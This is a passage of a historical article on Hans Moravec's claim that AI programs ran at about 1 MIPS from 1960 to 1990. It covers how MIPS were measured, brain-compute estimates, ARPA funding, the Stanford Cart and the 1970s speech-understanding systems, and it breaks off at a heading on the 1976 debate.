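# The AI compute freeze of 1960 to 1990 and the growth of computing power for AI since

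## What Moravec claimed and how computing power is measured

The AI compute freeze is the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim, made in the 1990s, that the typical artificial intelligence (AI) program ran at roughly one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from about 1960 to about 1990. Computing became vastly cheaper over those thirty years, but research groups bought cheaper machines and more of them, rather than faster ones. Around 1990 the price of a research computer stopped falling, and the speed available to a single program began doubling about every year. Moravec thought this explained much of the field's slow progress before 1990 and its quicker progress afterwards. Critics replied that AI had lacked knowledge and ideas more than speed.

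Moravec came to the question from robot vision. According to the *Hans Moravec biography* on his Carnegie Mellon site, he earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1980 with a camera-equipped robot. A large computer steered the robot through cluttered obstacle courses, taking about five hours per course. He then ran the Mobile Robot Lab at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote two books on the future of machine intelligence, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998).

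*When will computer hardware match the human brain* (Moravec 1998) gives the fullest statement of the claim. By Moravec's figures, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS". He wrote that the power available to AI programs then doubled yearly, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Going from 1 to 500 MIPS takes about nine doublings, so the pace was slightly faster than one a year on these numbers. The hundred-thousandfold figure matches the paper's figures for price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. Moravec wrote that computers doubled in capacity every two years until 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s. That makes ten doublings from 1960 to 1980 and nearly seven more by 1990, or a factor of about 100,000.

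Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a shorter version from 1997, gives slightly lower speeds for personal computers in the 1990s: 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997. Laboratories also had expensive workstations, which reached 100 MIPS by the middle of the decade, according to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

He also drew the claim as a chart. AI computers climb from about 0.1 MIPS to 1 MIPS around 1960, stay level for three decades, and then rise steeply toward 1,000 MIPS in the 1990s. Chess computers, marked with small knights, are the main exception, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines. Moravec captioned the chart "The long stall" in 1997 and *The big freeze* in his 1998 book. A later version, *AI's Sudden Boil*, extends it to 1,000 MIPS in 2000. In the captions, he attributes the plateau to AI researchers spreading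 their hardware money over more and cheaper machines, so that no single machine gained power. A companion chart, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), plots how many MIPS $1,000 would buy, using 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. That curve rises a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, while the curve for AI computers is flat for the last two of those decades.

### What a MIPS rating means

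An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or copying a value from memory. Instructions per second is an imperfect measure of speed because processors differ in how much work one instruction does. By the 1980s manufacturers had mostly stopped counting instructions and instead compared their machines with a reference computer. The reference was the VAX-11/780, a refrigerator-sized machine that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) introduced in the late 1970s. The Computer History Museum's *VAX 11/780 Computer* lists it at 1 MIPS and a price of $120,000 to $160,000.

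The VAX executed about 0.47 million instructions per second, not a million. Two DEC engineers, Emer and Clark (1984), reported the measurements behind this figure in *A Characterization of Processor Performance in the VAX-11/780*. They attached a hardware counter to the processor and recorded what it did during five hour-long workloads. The average instruction took 10.6 cycles of 200 nanoseconds each, but times varied widely. Excluding the work of locating its data, a simple instruction took little more than one cycle, while a decimal arithmetic instruction took about a hundred.

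A MIPS rating from the 1980s means "times as fast as a VAX-11/780", and even that depends on the program. Mashey (1988) explained the convention for the manufacturer MIPS Computer Systems in *MIPS Performance Brief 3.5, October 1988*. He wrote that a 20-mips machine is about 20 times as fast as the VAX on integer work, meaning 15 to 25 times. One DEC computer rated at 6 ran between 3 and 7 times as fast as the VAX. Mashey rated one of his own company's machines at 12, but noted that comparing it with a VAX running different software would have let him rate it at 17 to 19. The same brief lists two models of the Sun-3 workstation at 2 and 4 mips, while Moravec counted a typical Sun-3 as about 1.

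The figures for early machines are even less reliable. MIPS came into general use only in the 1980s, according to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). Kenneth Knight rated nearly 300 computers of the 1940s to 1960s using some 30 characteristics of each system, such as the time it took to perform particular arithmetic operations. Any MIPS figure for a 1960 computer is therefore a later conversion.

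Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, questioned the use of MIPS in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange in the journal that published the paper. He wrote that MIPS is very sensitive to the choice of benchmark and the design of the processor. He thought it probably works for comparing similar programs on similar machines, but it was much less clear to him how well it works for very different ones. He accepted it because he had no better measure, on the understanding that the results would be accurate to an order of magnitude. Moravec answered that he used MIPS only as a convenient common notation. For recent machines, he converted scores from standard benchmark suites to MIPS at fixed rates (one point on the Spec-95 suite counted as 40 MIPS, for example), and the suites usually agreed to within a factor of two.

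That answer applies to the 1990s but not to the 1960s. Still, ratings that are off by a factor of two or three could easily hide a threefold or fivefold rise between 1960 and 1990, but could not hide a hundred-thousandfold rise.

### From the retina to the housefly

Moravec often added that 1 MIPS was less than the computing power of an insect. In *MIPS and megabytes* (1998), he rated animals in MIPS by estimating the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behavior. His conversion starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs perform a similar task and the number of instructions they need is known.

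A human retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. It does this roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. Hence:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is by Moravec's reckoning about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If brain tissue computes as densely as retinal tissue, then:

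1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

Moravec then divided his estimate for the whole brain by its roughly 100 billion neurons, which gave a thousandth of a MIPS, or 1,000 instructions per second, for each neuron. He noted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron. He meant it for efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons. At this rate, a housefly's roughly 100,000 neurons are equivalent to 100 MIPS, which is why he compared the fly to a 100-MIPS robot of the mid-1990s. A 1-MIPS computer has a hundredth of the fly's computing power.

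Moravec's inputs are rough estimates, and he changed them between versions. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he described the retina as thinner and wider, with dimensions that make the brain only 40,000 to 50,000 times as large as the retina. He also allowed a few hundred instructions per detection instead of 100. The two changes roughly cancel, so the estimate for the brain stays near 100 million MIPS. In the same article, he called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

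Sandberg disputed that step. The retina is a flat, highly optimized and repetitive structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, so in Sandberg's view volumes of the two tissues are not comparable. He proposed comparing neuron counts instead. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina 10^8, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, where Moravec had 100,000. Sandberg concluded that 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but this must be a slip, because a smaller ratio lowers the estimate to 1 to 10 million MIPS. He also made a second estimate, which does come out higher than Moravec's. It assumes about 10^8 columns of cortical neurons, each linked to 1% of the others, for 10^14 links in all. At 100 spikes a second and one instruction per spike, that requires 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

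Moravec defended the use of volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons cost an animal about as much material and energy as one neuron of twice the size, so natural selection should maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. One neuron with ten thousand synapses (the junctions between neurons) might do the work of 50 with 50 synapses each. He conceded that the retina is atypical. Its importance and its need to be thin and transparent may have made it unusually dense in computation, in which case his figure for the brain is too high. Alternatively, the rest of the brain may have evolved better designs because it didn't need to be thin and transparent, in which case the figure is too low. He rejected counting spikes outright because he considered the result of a computation important, not the amount of switching used to produce it.

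Moravec had used neuron counts himself. He wrote in 2004 that they gave him an estimate of 10 trillion operations per second for the whole brain in the mid-1980s, up from one trillion in his first attempt in the 1970s. He then switched to volume, which gave 100 trillion (100 million MIPS), because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The choice of method makes a large difference to the estimate for the fly, because the published comparison scales up from retina to brain by volume and then down from brain to fly by neuron count. If he had scaled directly from retina to fly by neuron count, each neuron would have been worth 10 instructions per second and the fly 1 MIPS, the same as the computers of the freeze.

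Later estimates have not narrowed the range much. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy judged it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second are enough to match the human brain, ten times Moravec's number if one FLOP counts as one instruction. The full report uses a range from 10^13 to 10^17 for the signaling between neurons. Simulating the neurons themselves takes more computing power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites a 2008 estimate by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons.

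Moravec's forecast that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s depends on this scale, but the claimed freeze does not, because it concerns only whether AI computers stayed near 1 MIPS for thirty years.

### Where the savings went

The arithmetic behind dilution fits on one line:

power per program = price-performance × money per machine ÷ programs sharing the machine

This is an identity, so it holds whatever the numbers are. It shows what must have happened to the other terms if the left-hand side stayed flat while price-performance rose sharply.

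Suppose a laboratory pays $1 million for a computer that delivers 1 MIPS. Some years later, price-performance has improved a hundredfold, so $1 million would buy 100 MIPS. But the laboratory now buys $10,000 machines that each deliver 1 MIPS, so a program that has one machine to itself runs no faster than before. If the laboratory still has $1 million to spend, it can buy a hundred of these machines, and its total computing power grows a hundredfold. If its budget has shrunk, it can buy fewer. Moravec described funding falling while the number of machines rose.

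These are close to his own figures. The speeds and the last price below come from his 1998 paper, and the other prices come from his 1997 text. The right-hand column is speed divided by price.

| Period | Price of an AI research machine | Speed | MIPS per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960s | $10,000,000 | A good fraction of 1 MIPS | Under 0.1 |
| 1970s | $1,000,000 | Just under 1 MIPS | About 1 |
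| Early 1980s | $100,000 | 1 MIPS | 10 |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS | About 100 |
| 1990 | $1,000 | 1 MIPS | 1,000 |

The fall in price and the improvement in price-performance cancel only roughly. A fall from $10 million to $1,000 is ten-thousandfold, but Moravec had price-performance improving a hundred-thousandfold from 1960, which leaves a tenfold rise in power per machine unexplained. The gap is larger in the 1998 paper, where he put the machines of the 1960s at a few million dollars. The computers of 1960 may have been nearer 0.1 MIPS than 1, or the figures may be too rounded for this calculation. Hardware records are a better test of how flat computing power per machine was.

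A machine's computing power equals its price multiplied by its computing power per dollar. After 1990, buyers stopped switching to cheaper machines, so the amount spent per machine held steady and every gain in computing power per dollar made the machines faster.

### Speed, share and total

"The computing power available to a program" can mean the speed of the machine it runs on, the share of that speed that one user gets, or the total number of operations a project can afford. Moravec's chart shows the speed of the machine. The other two quantities can follow quite different trends.

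A user's share of a computer matters because most AI researchers before the mid-1980s worked by time-sharing, in which one computer runs many people's programs in turn. The two working VAXes that Emer and Clark measured at DEC had about 15 and 30 users logged in. If 30 people all ran heavy programs at once, each would get a thirtieth of the machine. Usually most users are typing or thinking, so each running program gets a larger share, and late at night one user may have nearly the whole machine. A researcher who moved from a crowded 1-MIPS VAX to a personal 1-MIPS workstation therefore gained computing power, though a chart of machine speeds would show no change. Moravec wrote of the luxury of escaping the delays of shared machines. Measured by each user's share, the freeze began to end some years before 1990.

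The total number of operations a computer performs depends on how long it runs as well as how fast it is. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer before it found a proof that mathematicians had sought for sixty years. That comes to about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions, which a 1-MIPS machine could have executed in a little under five years. Projects can also use several machines at once. Moravec mentioned running learning programs on a few dozen workstations at a time, for weeks over holiday periods when nobody else wanted them.

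Running a program for longer or on more machines doesn't help a robot that has to react to what is in front of it. Moravec's 1980 robot took five hours to complete a course. A 1-MIPS computer can execute 18 billion instructions in that time, and a 1,000-MIPS computer can execute as many in 18 seconds. Moravec also wrote that borrowing the department's workstations every day to steer a robot was impractical because their users started to complain. A proof search or a learning program depends instead on the total number of operations. Modern estimates of training compute count the total operations used to train a machine-learning system. That total can rise even in years when machines get no faster.

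### Memory

Programs need memory as well as speed. Moravec observed that the ratio between the two had stayed constant through the history of computing, at about one megabyte of memory per MIPS. In 1980 a medium-sized machine ran at about 1 MIPS and held one megabyte, and a supercomputer ten years later had a thousand times as much of both. Dividing memory by speed gives the time a computer needs to go through its entire memory once. At this ratio it takes about a second, which is a comfortable wait for a person using the computer.

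He explained the ratio by what customers will tolerate. The first Apple Macintosh, in 1984, had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, and it seemed fast but could run only small programs. The last model with the same processor speed had four megabytes and was intolerably slow with programs large enough to fill them. Buyers keep weighing whether the next dollar is better spent on speed or memory, which brings the two back into balance. The VAX also gained memory. The museum's listing starts at one megabyte, and the machines that Emer and Clark measured a few years later had eight.

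Computer engineers knew this rule as the memory law of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. According to *Petascale Computational Systems*, the law sets the ratio of megabytes to MIPS in a balanced system at 1, but the ratio has since risen.

If the rule held for AI machines, a freeze at 1 MIPS also froze memory at about one megabyte. For vision, this was as bad as the lack of speed. An image of a million points, at one byte a point, fills a megabyte and leaves no room for the program that analyzes it. Moravec recalled that on 1-MIPS computers a single image filled the memory, just scanning it took seconds, and serious analysis took hours.

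## 1956 to 1979: from the largest computers to a decade on the PDP-10

The first AI researchers did not have to buy their computers. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, mostly for salaries and expenses, toward the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing. By that summer Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J.C. Shaw had written Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. They did much of the programming at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force research contractor, on a computer the Air Force had paid for. In 1957 John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky set up an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) through a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded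 electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch, and they helped supervise his mathematics students.

Arthur Samuel worked at IBM and had better access to computers than most researchers. By 1958 his checkers program ran on an IBM 704, the company's largest vacuum-tube computer. The program tuned its own formula for scoring board positions, and Moravec credits it with a win over Robert Nealey, a Connecticut champion. The 704 was also common at the few AI centers of the 1950s, and Moravec compares its cost to that of a supercomputer in the 1990s. IBM's enthusiasm soon cooled, and an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI, though the company continued its work on checkers and chess.

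Machine translation also brought in government money. Moravec describes a large project to translate Russian scientific literature into English. By 1960 the early translation and reasoning programs had disappointed their sponsors, but the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had made the US government afraid of technological surprises. According to Moravec, it kept supporting AI "moderately, just in case", which paid for medium-sized computers but no longer for the largest ones.

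### ARPA and the shared computer

From 1962 the main funder was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Defense Department agency created in response to Sputnik and called DARPA for most of the time since 1972. That year it opened an office for computing research under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers interactively instead of handing in jobs and waiting for the results. By 1965 the office had a budget of $15 million, far larger than those of other agencies in the field, according to the National Research Council.

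The office turned AI from a handful of small projects into a large enterprise. It began with MIT and the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University). Stanford became the third main center after McCarthy moved there. In 1965 the office raised Stanford's allocation so the university could upgrade its computers and start five team projects in AI. In 1966 the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) opened its own AI center, where researchers built a mobile robot called Shakey.

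ARPA gave out its money in large blocks, often for several years at a time. A program manager with a good idea had to convince only two people, the director of the office and the director of the agency. Robert Taylor, who ran the office from 1966, could not remember ever funding a single individual's work. Concentrating the money this way gave a few universities enough for a computer of their own and a staff to run it. These universities trained many graduate students, but ARPA did little to help them continue the same work once they had taken jobs elsewhere, so the number of AI groups could grow faster than the number of well-equipped laboratories.

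Much of the early money went into time-sharing, which made economic sense because large computers gave more computing power per dollar than small ones. According to the National Research Council, the power of a mainframe at the time rose with the square of its price, so twice the money bought four times the speed. If ten groups could each afford a machine with a speed of 1, they could pool their money and buy one with a speed of 100. Each group would then get a speed of 10 when all ten were computing at once, and 100 when it had the machine to itself.

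MIT's Project MAC received the largest time-sharing grant. ARPA began funding it in 1963, and by 1970 it had received $25 million. At first its researchers used the Compatible Time-Sharing System, which ran on an IBM 7090 and later a 7094. The system had 24 terminals across the campus in 1964 and eventually had 160, of which 30 could be used at once. The researchers still wanted more computing power, and in 1965 they began designing a successor, Multics, which eventually supported 300 simultaneous users, most of whom were not doing AI.

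At Stanford, McCarthy started in 1963 with a PDP-1, a small DEC computer. Les Earnest, who joined him two years later, recalls in *Sail Away* that the PDP-1 was not powerful, so the group connected it to a disk on the university's IBM 7090. A user could edit a program on the PDP-1, send the heavy computation to the IBM machine, and inspect the results back on the PDP-1. This made sense because editing text needs a quick response but very little computing. The group's heaviest programs still ran on a large machine it did not own.

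In June 1966 the new Stanford AI Laboratory got its own computer, a PDP-6. A humorous autobiography of the machine, held in the SAILDART archive of the laboratory's files, lists eight teletypes, eight drives for small reels of tape, and at first no disks. Users kept their programs on the tapes. To run anything, they had to reserve a tape drive and part of the memory, paying in an invented currency. A program that needed most of the memory was therefore a problem for everybody else, even when the processor had spare capacity.

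### How deep the cuts went

Machine translation lost its funding first. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, a history of speech research, attributes the end of US support to a 1966 report by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by the Bell Laboratories engineer John Pierce. The committee judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Most translation groups were separate from the ARPA laboratories, so the report did not directly reduce funding at MIT or Stanford.

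The ARPA laboratories came under pressure three years later. Lawrence Roberts became director of ARPA's computing office in 1969, and under him AI became a formal program with its own budget line. This made it easier for the Defense Department and Congress to question the spending. In November of that year, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the Defense Department's basic research to be of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. The department moved several of its basic computing programs to the National Science Foundation. Roberts and his successors now had to justify AI by its immediate value to the military.

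In 1973, the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He was skeptical of the field and harshest about robotics, and he attributed whatever successes AI had to older disciplines. British support for AI shrank afterwards. The report's effect in America is less clear. A Defense Department panel that included leading AI researchers raised some of the same questions, and ARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. The historian James Fleck thought that Lighthill's report had considerably sharpened the focus of AI research, but the AI researcher Saul Amarel said that "it didn't affect this country".

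Sources disagree about how much AI funding fell. Moravec wrote that support for military-related research declined sharply around 1970, and that the laboratories had to seek small grants from science agencies and industry while making do with aging equipment. According to the National Research Council's history, the change was mainly in the conditions attached to the money. ARPA wanted more interim reports and more tangible results, but the flow of AI funds to Carnegie, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". No complete yearly series exists to settle the question, but a few budget figures help.

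| Funding from ARPA | Period | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing office, all subjects | 1965 | $15 million |
| Project MAC at MIT, all subjects | 1963–1970 | $25 million in total |
| AI research within Project MAC | 1960s | About a third of $2.3 million a year |
| Stanford AI Laboratory | 1973–74 | $1.25 million |
| Speech-understanding program, several groups | 1971–1976 | $3 million a year |

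A third of $2.3 million is about $770,000. American consumer prices rose by about 60% between 1964 and 1974, so Stanford's $1.25 million was worth roughly $790,000 in 1964 dollars. The Stanford laboratory therefore had about as much real money from ARPA in the supposedly lean years as MIT's AI researchers had in the 1960s. Comparing two different universities is only suggestive, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse. The speech program added $3 million a year from 1971, more than twice the Stanford laboratory's budget.

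Inflation did hurt laboratories. Prices roughly doubled between 1969 and 1979, so a grant that stayed level in cash could pay for only about half as much in salaries by the end of the decade. The money also had to support more people. By the National Research Council's count, ARPA's AI funding eventually created a top tier of four institutions and a second tier that included nine more universities. The evidence therefore fits the claim that AI funding grew "more slowly than the number of groups" better than the claim that it fell. Moravec was still probably right about the shabby equipment, since a laboratory can keep its staff and go ten years without a new computer.

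### The PDP-10 laboratories

Stanford's AI laboratory, which had used a PDP-6 since 1966, installed a PDP-10 in September 1968, according to the Computer History Wiki, and kept it as the main processor until the late 1970s. The laboratory also kept the PDP-6. Staff were still dealing with DEC about it in September 1976, and one message in the SAILDART archive passes on a request for a letter promising that DEC would never hear about that computer again.

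Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) described the PDP-10, DEC's successor to the PDP-6, as the standard computer for AI. DEC designed it with time-sharing and unusual programming languages in mind, including LISP, which McCarthy invented in 1958 and most American AI researchers used. LISP stores everything as linked pairs of memory addresses. An address on the PDP-10 took 18 bits, so a pair fitted exactly into one of its 36-bit words.

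The 18-bit address also limited each program to 2^18, or 262,144, words of memory, which is about 1.2 megabytes. On the standard machines of the 1970s, a laboratory that bought more memory could keep more users' programs loaded at once, but no single program could grow past that size.

DEC followed the original KA10 processor of 1967 with improved versions, the KI10 in 1972 and the KL10 in 1975. Moravec wrote that a KA10 system had cost about half a million dollars when new. The largest scientific computers of 1976 sold for around $10 million, 20 times as much, and were about 100 times as fast. They still gave more speed per dollar, but they no longer had the full advantage predicted by the square rule behind time-sharing, under which 20 times the price should have bought 400 times the speed. The comparison even favors the large machines a little, because the KA10's price was several years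 older.

No AI laboratory could afford one on its own. Ten million dollars was eight years of the Stanford laboratory's ARPA budget, including salaries. Nuclear weapons laboratories, however, kept buying the fastest machines available, such as the Control Data 6600, the STAR-100 and the Cray-1, often enough that manufacturers could count on them as customers. Moravec later contrasted their repeated upgrades with AI, which "limped for a decade on old hardware".

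ARPA as a whole might have been able to buy one of the largest computers. The speech program's five-year budget of $15 million would have covered one, with $5 million left over. But the program also had to pay its researchers and fund groups at several institutions.

Researchers at different institutions also shared computers. The National Institutes of Health paid for one at Stanford that served medical AI projects around the country, as Stanford University's *SUMEX-AIM Resource Progress Report* for 1977–78 explains. Small groups could use a machine that they could never have bought, but they had to compete with one another for time on it.

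In the late 1970s the Stanford AI Laboratory got a KL10 from DEC. Moravec called it a gift in return for the laboratory's contribution to the design, while the Computer History Wiki describes it as a trade. Moravec rated the KL10 at 1.5 MIPS, against just under 1 for the PDP-10s that AI researchers had used for most of the decade. After ten years, one of the three best-funded AI laboratories in the country had less than doubled the speed of its main computer.

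### Ten minutes to move one meter

Moravec's camera-equipped robot, the Stanford Cart, shows what this meant for a program that needed most of a computer. The cart was about the size of a card table and received its commands by radio. Moravec's doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), describes how it avoided obstacles. At each stop, the camera slid sideways along a track and took nine pictures. The program picked out distinctive points in the middle picture, found them in the other eight, and used how much each point had shifted to calculate its distance. It then compared these points with those from the previous stop to work out how far the cart had actually moved. Then it planned a path around any obstacles and drove the cart forward about a meter.

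Each of these steps took 10 to 15 minutes on a lightly loaded KL10, so the cart covered 3 to 5 meters an hour. At 1.5 MIPS, the computer could run 0.9 to 1.35 billion instructions per step. *Stanford Cart*, a page on the robot's history, puts the same computer at about 2.5 MIPS, which gives 1.5 to 2.25 billion. Both ranges are upper limits, because other users took some of the processor's time and the program also had to wait for the pictures. About a billion instructions per meter is a reasonable summary.

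Moravec could rarely get the computer when it was that lightly loaded. An interesting obstacle course was at least 15 meters long and took the cart 3 to 5 hours with few other users on the computer. The cart's batteries lasted at most five hours. In the last weeks before the laboratory moved to another building, the load was light enough only on some nights between two and six in the morning, and on some weekend mornings. The full system was ready two weeks before the move. Moravec spent the first week fixing bugs and the second on test runs. He made three full runs of about 20 meters each, two indoors and one outdoors. He stopped one of the indoor runs before the final gap because the batteries were running down and more people were logging in.

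Slowness also caused some of the errors. In the outdoor run, the shadows moved by up to half a meter between stops. The program tended to track sharp edges like theirs, so it treated the moving shadows as fixed objects and estimated the cart's position less accurately.

A faster computer would not have fixed every problem. The program had trouble detecting plain white cardboard obstacles because they had too few distinctive points. It also sometimes misjudged the cart's movement, which Moravec traced to an oversight he considered almost trivial. At one stage, the program did not use its estimate of how far the motors should have moved the cart. When he corrected this and reran the program on the stored outdoor pictures, nearly all of the position errors disappeared. He could not test the correction on the moving cart because the new building was too cramped.

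This case illustrates how hard it is to separate a lack of speed from a lack of ideas. The fault was in the program, and fixing it took no extra computing power. But Moravec found it only after full runs, and he could make few of those because each took a whole night. With a computer 100 times as fast, he could have found it in an afternoon.

An earlier version of the cart had been much quicker. It drove in a straight line down a road by tracking points on the horizon, and each step took at most 15 seconds on the slower KA10. To avoid obstacles, the cart needed the distances to many nearby points. When Moravec tried to get these from the cart's own motion, the program reached a wrong answer 10 to 20% of the time. Using nine pictures took more computing time but solved this problem by giving the program many chances to check each distance. He got the idea from watching pet lizards, which swayed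 their heads from side to side before they pounced on a fly.

Money for equipment was even scarcer than computer time. The laboratory had got the cart free from Stanford's mechanical engineers, without its video and control electronics. An earlier student, Rod Schmidt, took 18 months to build a video transmitter for it. When the cart fell off a ramp, Moravec worked for another nine months trying to repair or replace the transmitter. A commercial one cost $4,000, ten times as much as the laboratory had ever spent on hardware for the cart. McCarthy eventually agreed to buy one with ARPA funds, after Moravec had shown that he could do some vision work. Moravec pointed out that the two students' salaries over those 27 months had cost considerably more than $4,000. The laboratory could pay people more easily than it could buy equipment, which may help explain why it kept a computer for so long.

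### A speech program for a computer nobody had

The largest AI project of the decade did plan for more computing power. In 1971 ARPA began a five-year program to build systems that could understand connected speech. Roberts went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, again led by Pierce. He wanted the systems to handle a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker, but a study group that included Newell persuaded him to accept 1,000 words on a restricted subject.

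The group also wrote down how much computing the system could use. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon, gives the specification: the system should answer in "a few times real-time" on a 100-MIPS machine. Taking "a few" as three:

100 million instructions per second × 3 seconds of computing per second of speech = 300 million instructions per second of speech

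Reddy uses this figure of about 300 million as the target, so the often-repeated story about a 100-MIPS machine is true. The planners had allowed for a computer about a hundred times as fast as the PDP-10s AI researchers were using. Moravec estimated in 1976 that the largest scientific computers ran near that speed and cost $10 million each. Carnegie Mellon's speech group used a KA10.

Harpy, which the group demonstrated in September 1976, met the target anyway. It recognized 1,011 words and misunderstood 5% of what people said to it, against a goal of under 10%. It needed roughly 30 million instructions for each second of speech, about a tenth of the computing allowance. A 1-MIPS computer takes half a minute to execute that many, and the KA10 was slower, so a three-second question took at least a minute and a half. On the machine in the specification, Harpy would have easily kept up with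 the speaker.

Harpy was the third in a series of systems at Carnegie Mellon, and Reddy's figures show how the group traded off computing against accuracy. The first two rows are averages over several smaller tasks, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

| System | Demonstrated | Instructions per second of speech | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearsay-I | 1972 | 3 to 15 million | 69% of sentences |
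| Dragon | 1974 | 14 to 50 million | 51% of sentences |
| Harpy | 1976 | About 30 million | 5% misunderstood |
| Hearsay-II | 1976 | 2 to 20 times Harpy's | 16% misunderstood, with a simple grammar |

Hearsay-I followed the most promising interpretation first and backed up when it failed. Dragon, built by the doctoral student James Baker, put every allowed pronunciation of every allowed sentence into one large network and searched all paths at once for the most probable. It was more accurate than Hearsay-I but much slower. Harpy kept Dragon's network but searched far less of it. At each point in the sentence, it kept only the best path so far and those close to it. This method, called beam search, can lose the right answer if it looks unlikely early on, but it greatly reduces the computation needed. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) describes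 another approach, in which independent processes cooperate on one problem. Hearsay-II was slower than Harpy and made more errors on the same task.

Harpy is good evidence for the view that better ideas can replace computing power. If the user was willing to wait, its search method did on a KA10 what the planners thought would need a machine a hundred times as fast. But slow machines also affected the choice of methods. Harpy gave up the transition probabilities that were part of Dragon's statistical model. After his doctorate, Baker went to IBM with his wife Janet, also a speech researcher, and they developed a more general statistical program with a 1,000-word vocabulary. It took about an hour to decode one sentence on an IBM System/370 mainframe. Their approach later became the basis of commercial dictation software, but in the 1970s a research group with a time-shared computer could hardly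 have used it for daily experiments.

ARPA did not continue the program. The researchers and their sponsors had never agreed on exactly how to test the systems, and some ARPA managers thought the program had failed. Licklider felt that it had met its main objectives but had not produced a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". A system that answered at once might have been more persuasive than one that took minutes, but the dispute over the tests would have remained.

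### Attempts to build something faster

Some laboratories tried to build machines they could not buy. At Carnegie Mellon, engineers connected 16 PDP-11 minicomputers to a shared memory and called the result C.mmp. By about 1977, a member of the speech group had a version of Harpy running on it faster than real time for several tasks. This was a large improvement over the KA10, using inexpensive processors.

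It did not spread, because a program can benefit from 16 processors only if it is divided into parts that can run at the same time. Harpy's search divided fairly well, since the computer could examine many paths independently. But a doctoral student had to do research to work out how to divide it, and others at Carnegie Mellon were still studying how to divide the Hearsay systems. A researcher with an ordinary LISP program would have had to redesign it and give up the software that came with the PDP-10.

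Stanford's engineers took a more conservative route with Super Foonly, a project to build a much faster computer that would run existing PDP-10 programs without changes. They wrote one of the first computer-aided design systems to draw its circuits. ARPA withdrew its support in 1974, before the laboratory had built the machine. Several of the designers went to DEC and worked on the KL10, which gave Stanford a claim on one. The project eventually reached AI researchers as a product that DEC had designed for ordinary customers. The gain in speed was modest, and all the users of a laboratory had to share it.

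Other members of the team founded a company, also called Foonly, which sold small numbers of PDP-10-compatible computers. Stanford's computer music center used one, as did the S-1 project at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. The project's engineers, several of them from Stanford, wanted to build a computer comparable to the fastest commercial machines. They produced prototypes over several years, but AI laboratories were never able to order one.

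A laboratory that built its own computer had to maintain it and write or adapt an operating system, a LISP and the other software that DEC's customers already had. It also had to get funding for several years in a row from an agency that now wanted results it could show to the military, so most groups sensibly stayed with the PDP-10.

Meanwhile, DEC's cheaper machines were catching up. Reddy's group wrote a version of Harpy called Locust for the PDP-11/40E, a minicomputer with too little memory for Harpy's network. Locust kept the network on disk and loaded pieces as needed. By about 1977 it was working with the full vocabulary of 1,011 words and was about as fast and accurate as Harpy on the KA10.

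## The 1976 argument over whether AI needed faster computers

In May 1976 Moravec, still working on the Stanford Cart, wrote an essay arguing that AI was making slow progress mainly because its computers were far too weak. By the end of the month his adviser, McCarthy, had typed out a list of objections.

### Moravec's case

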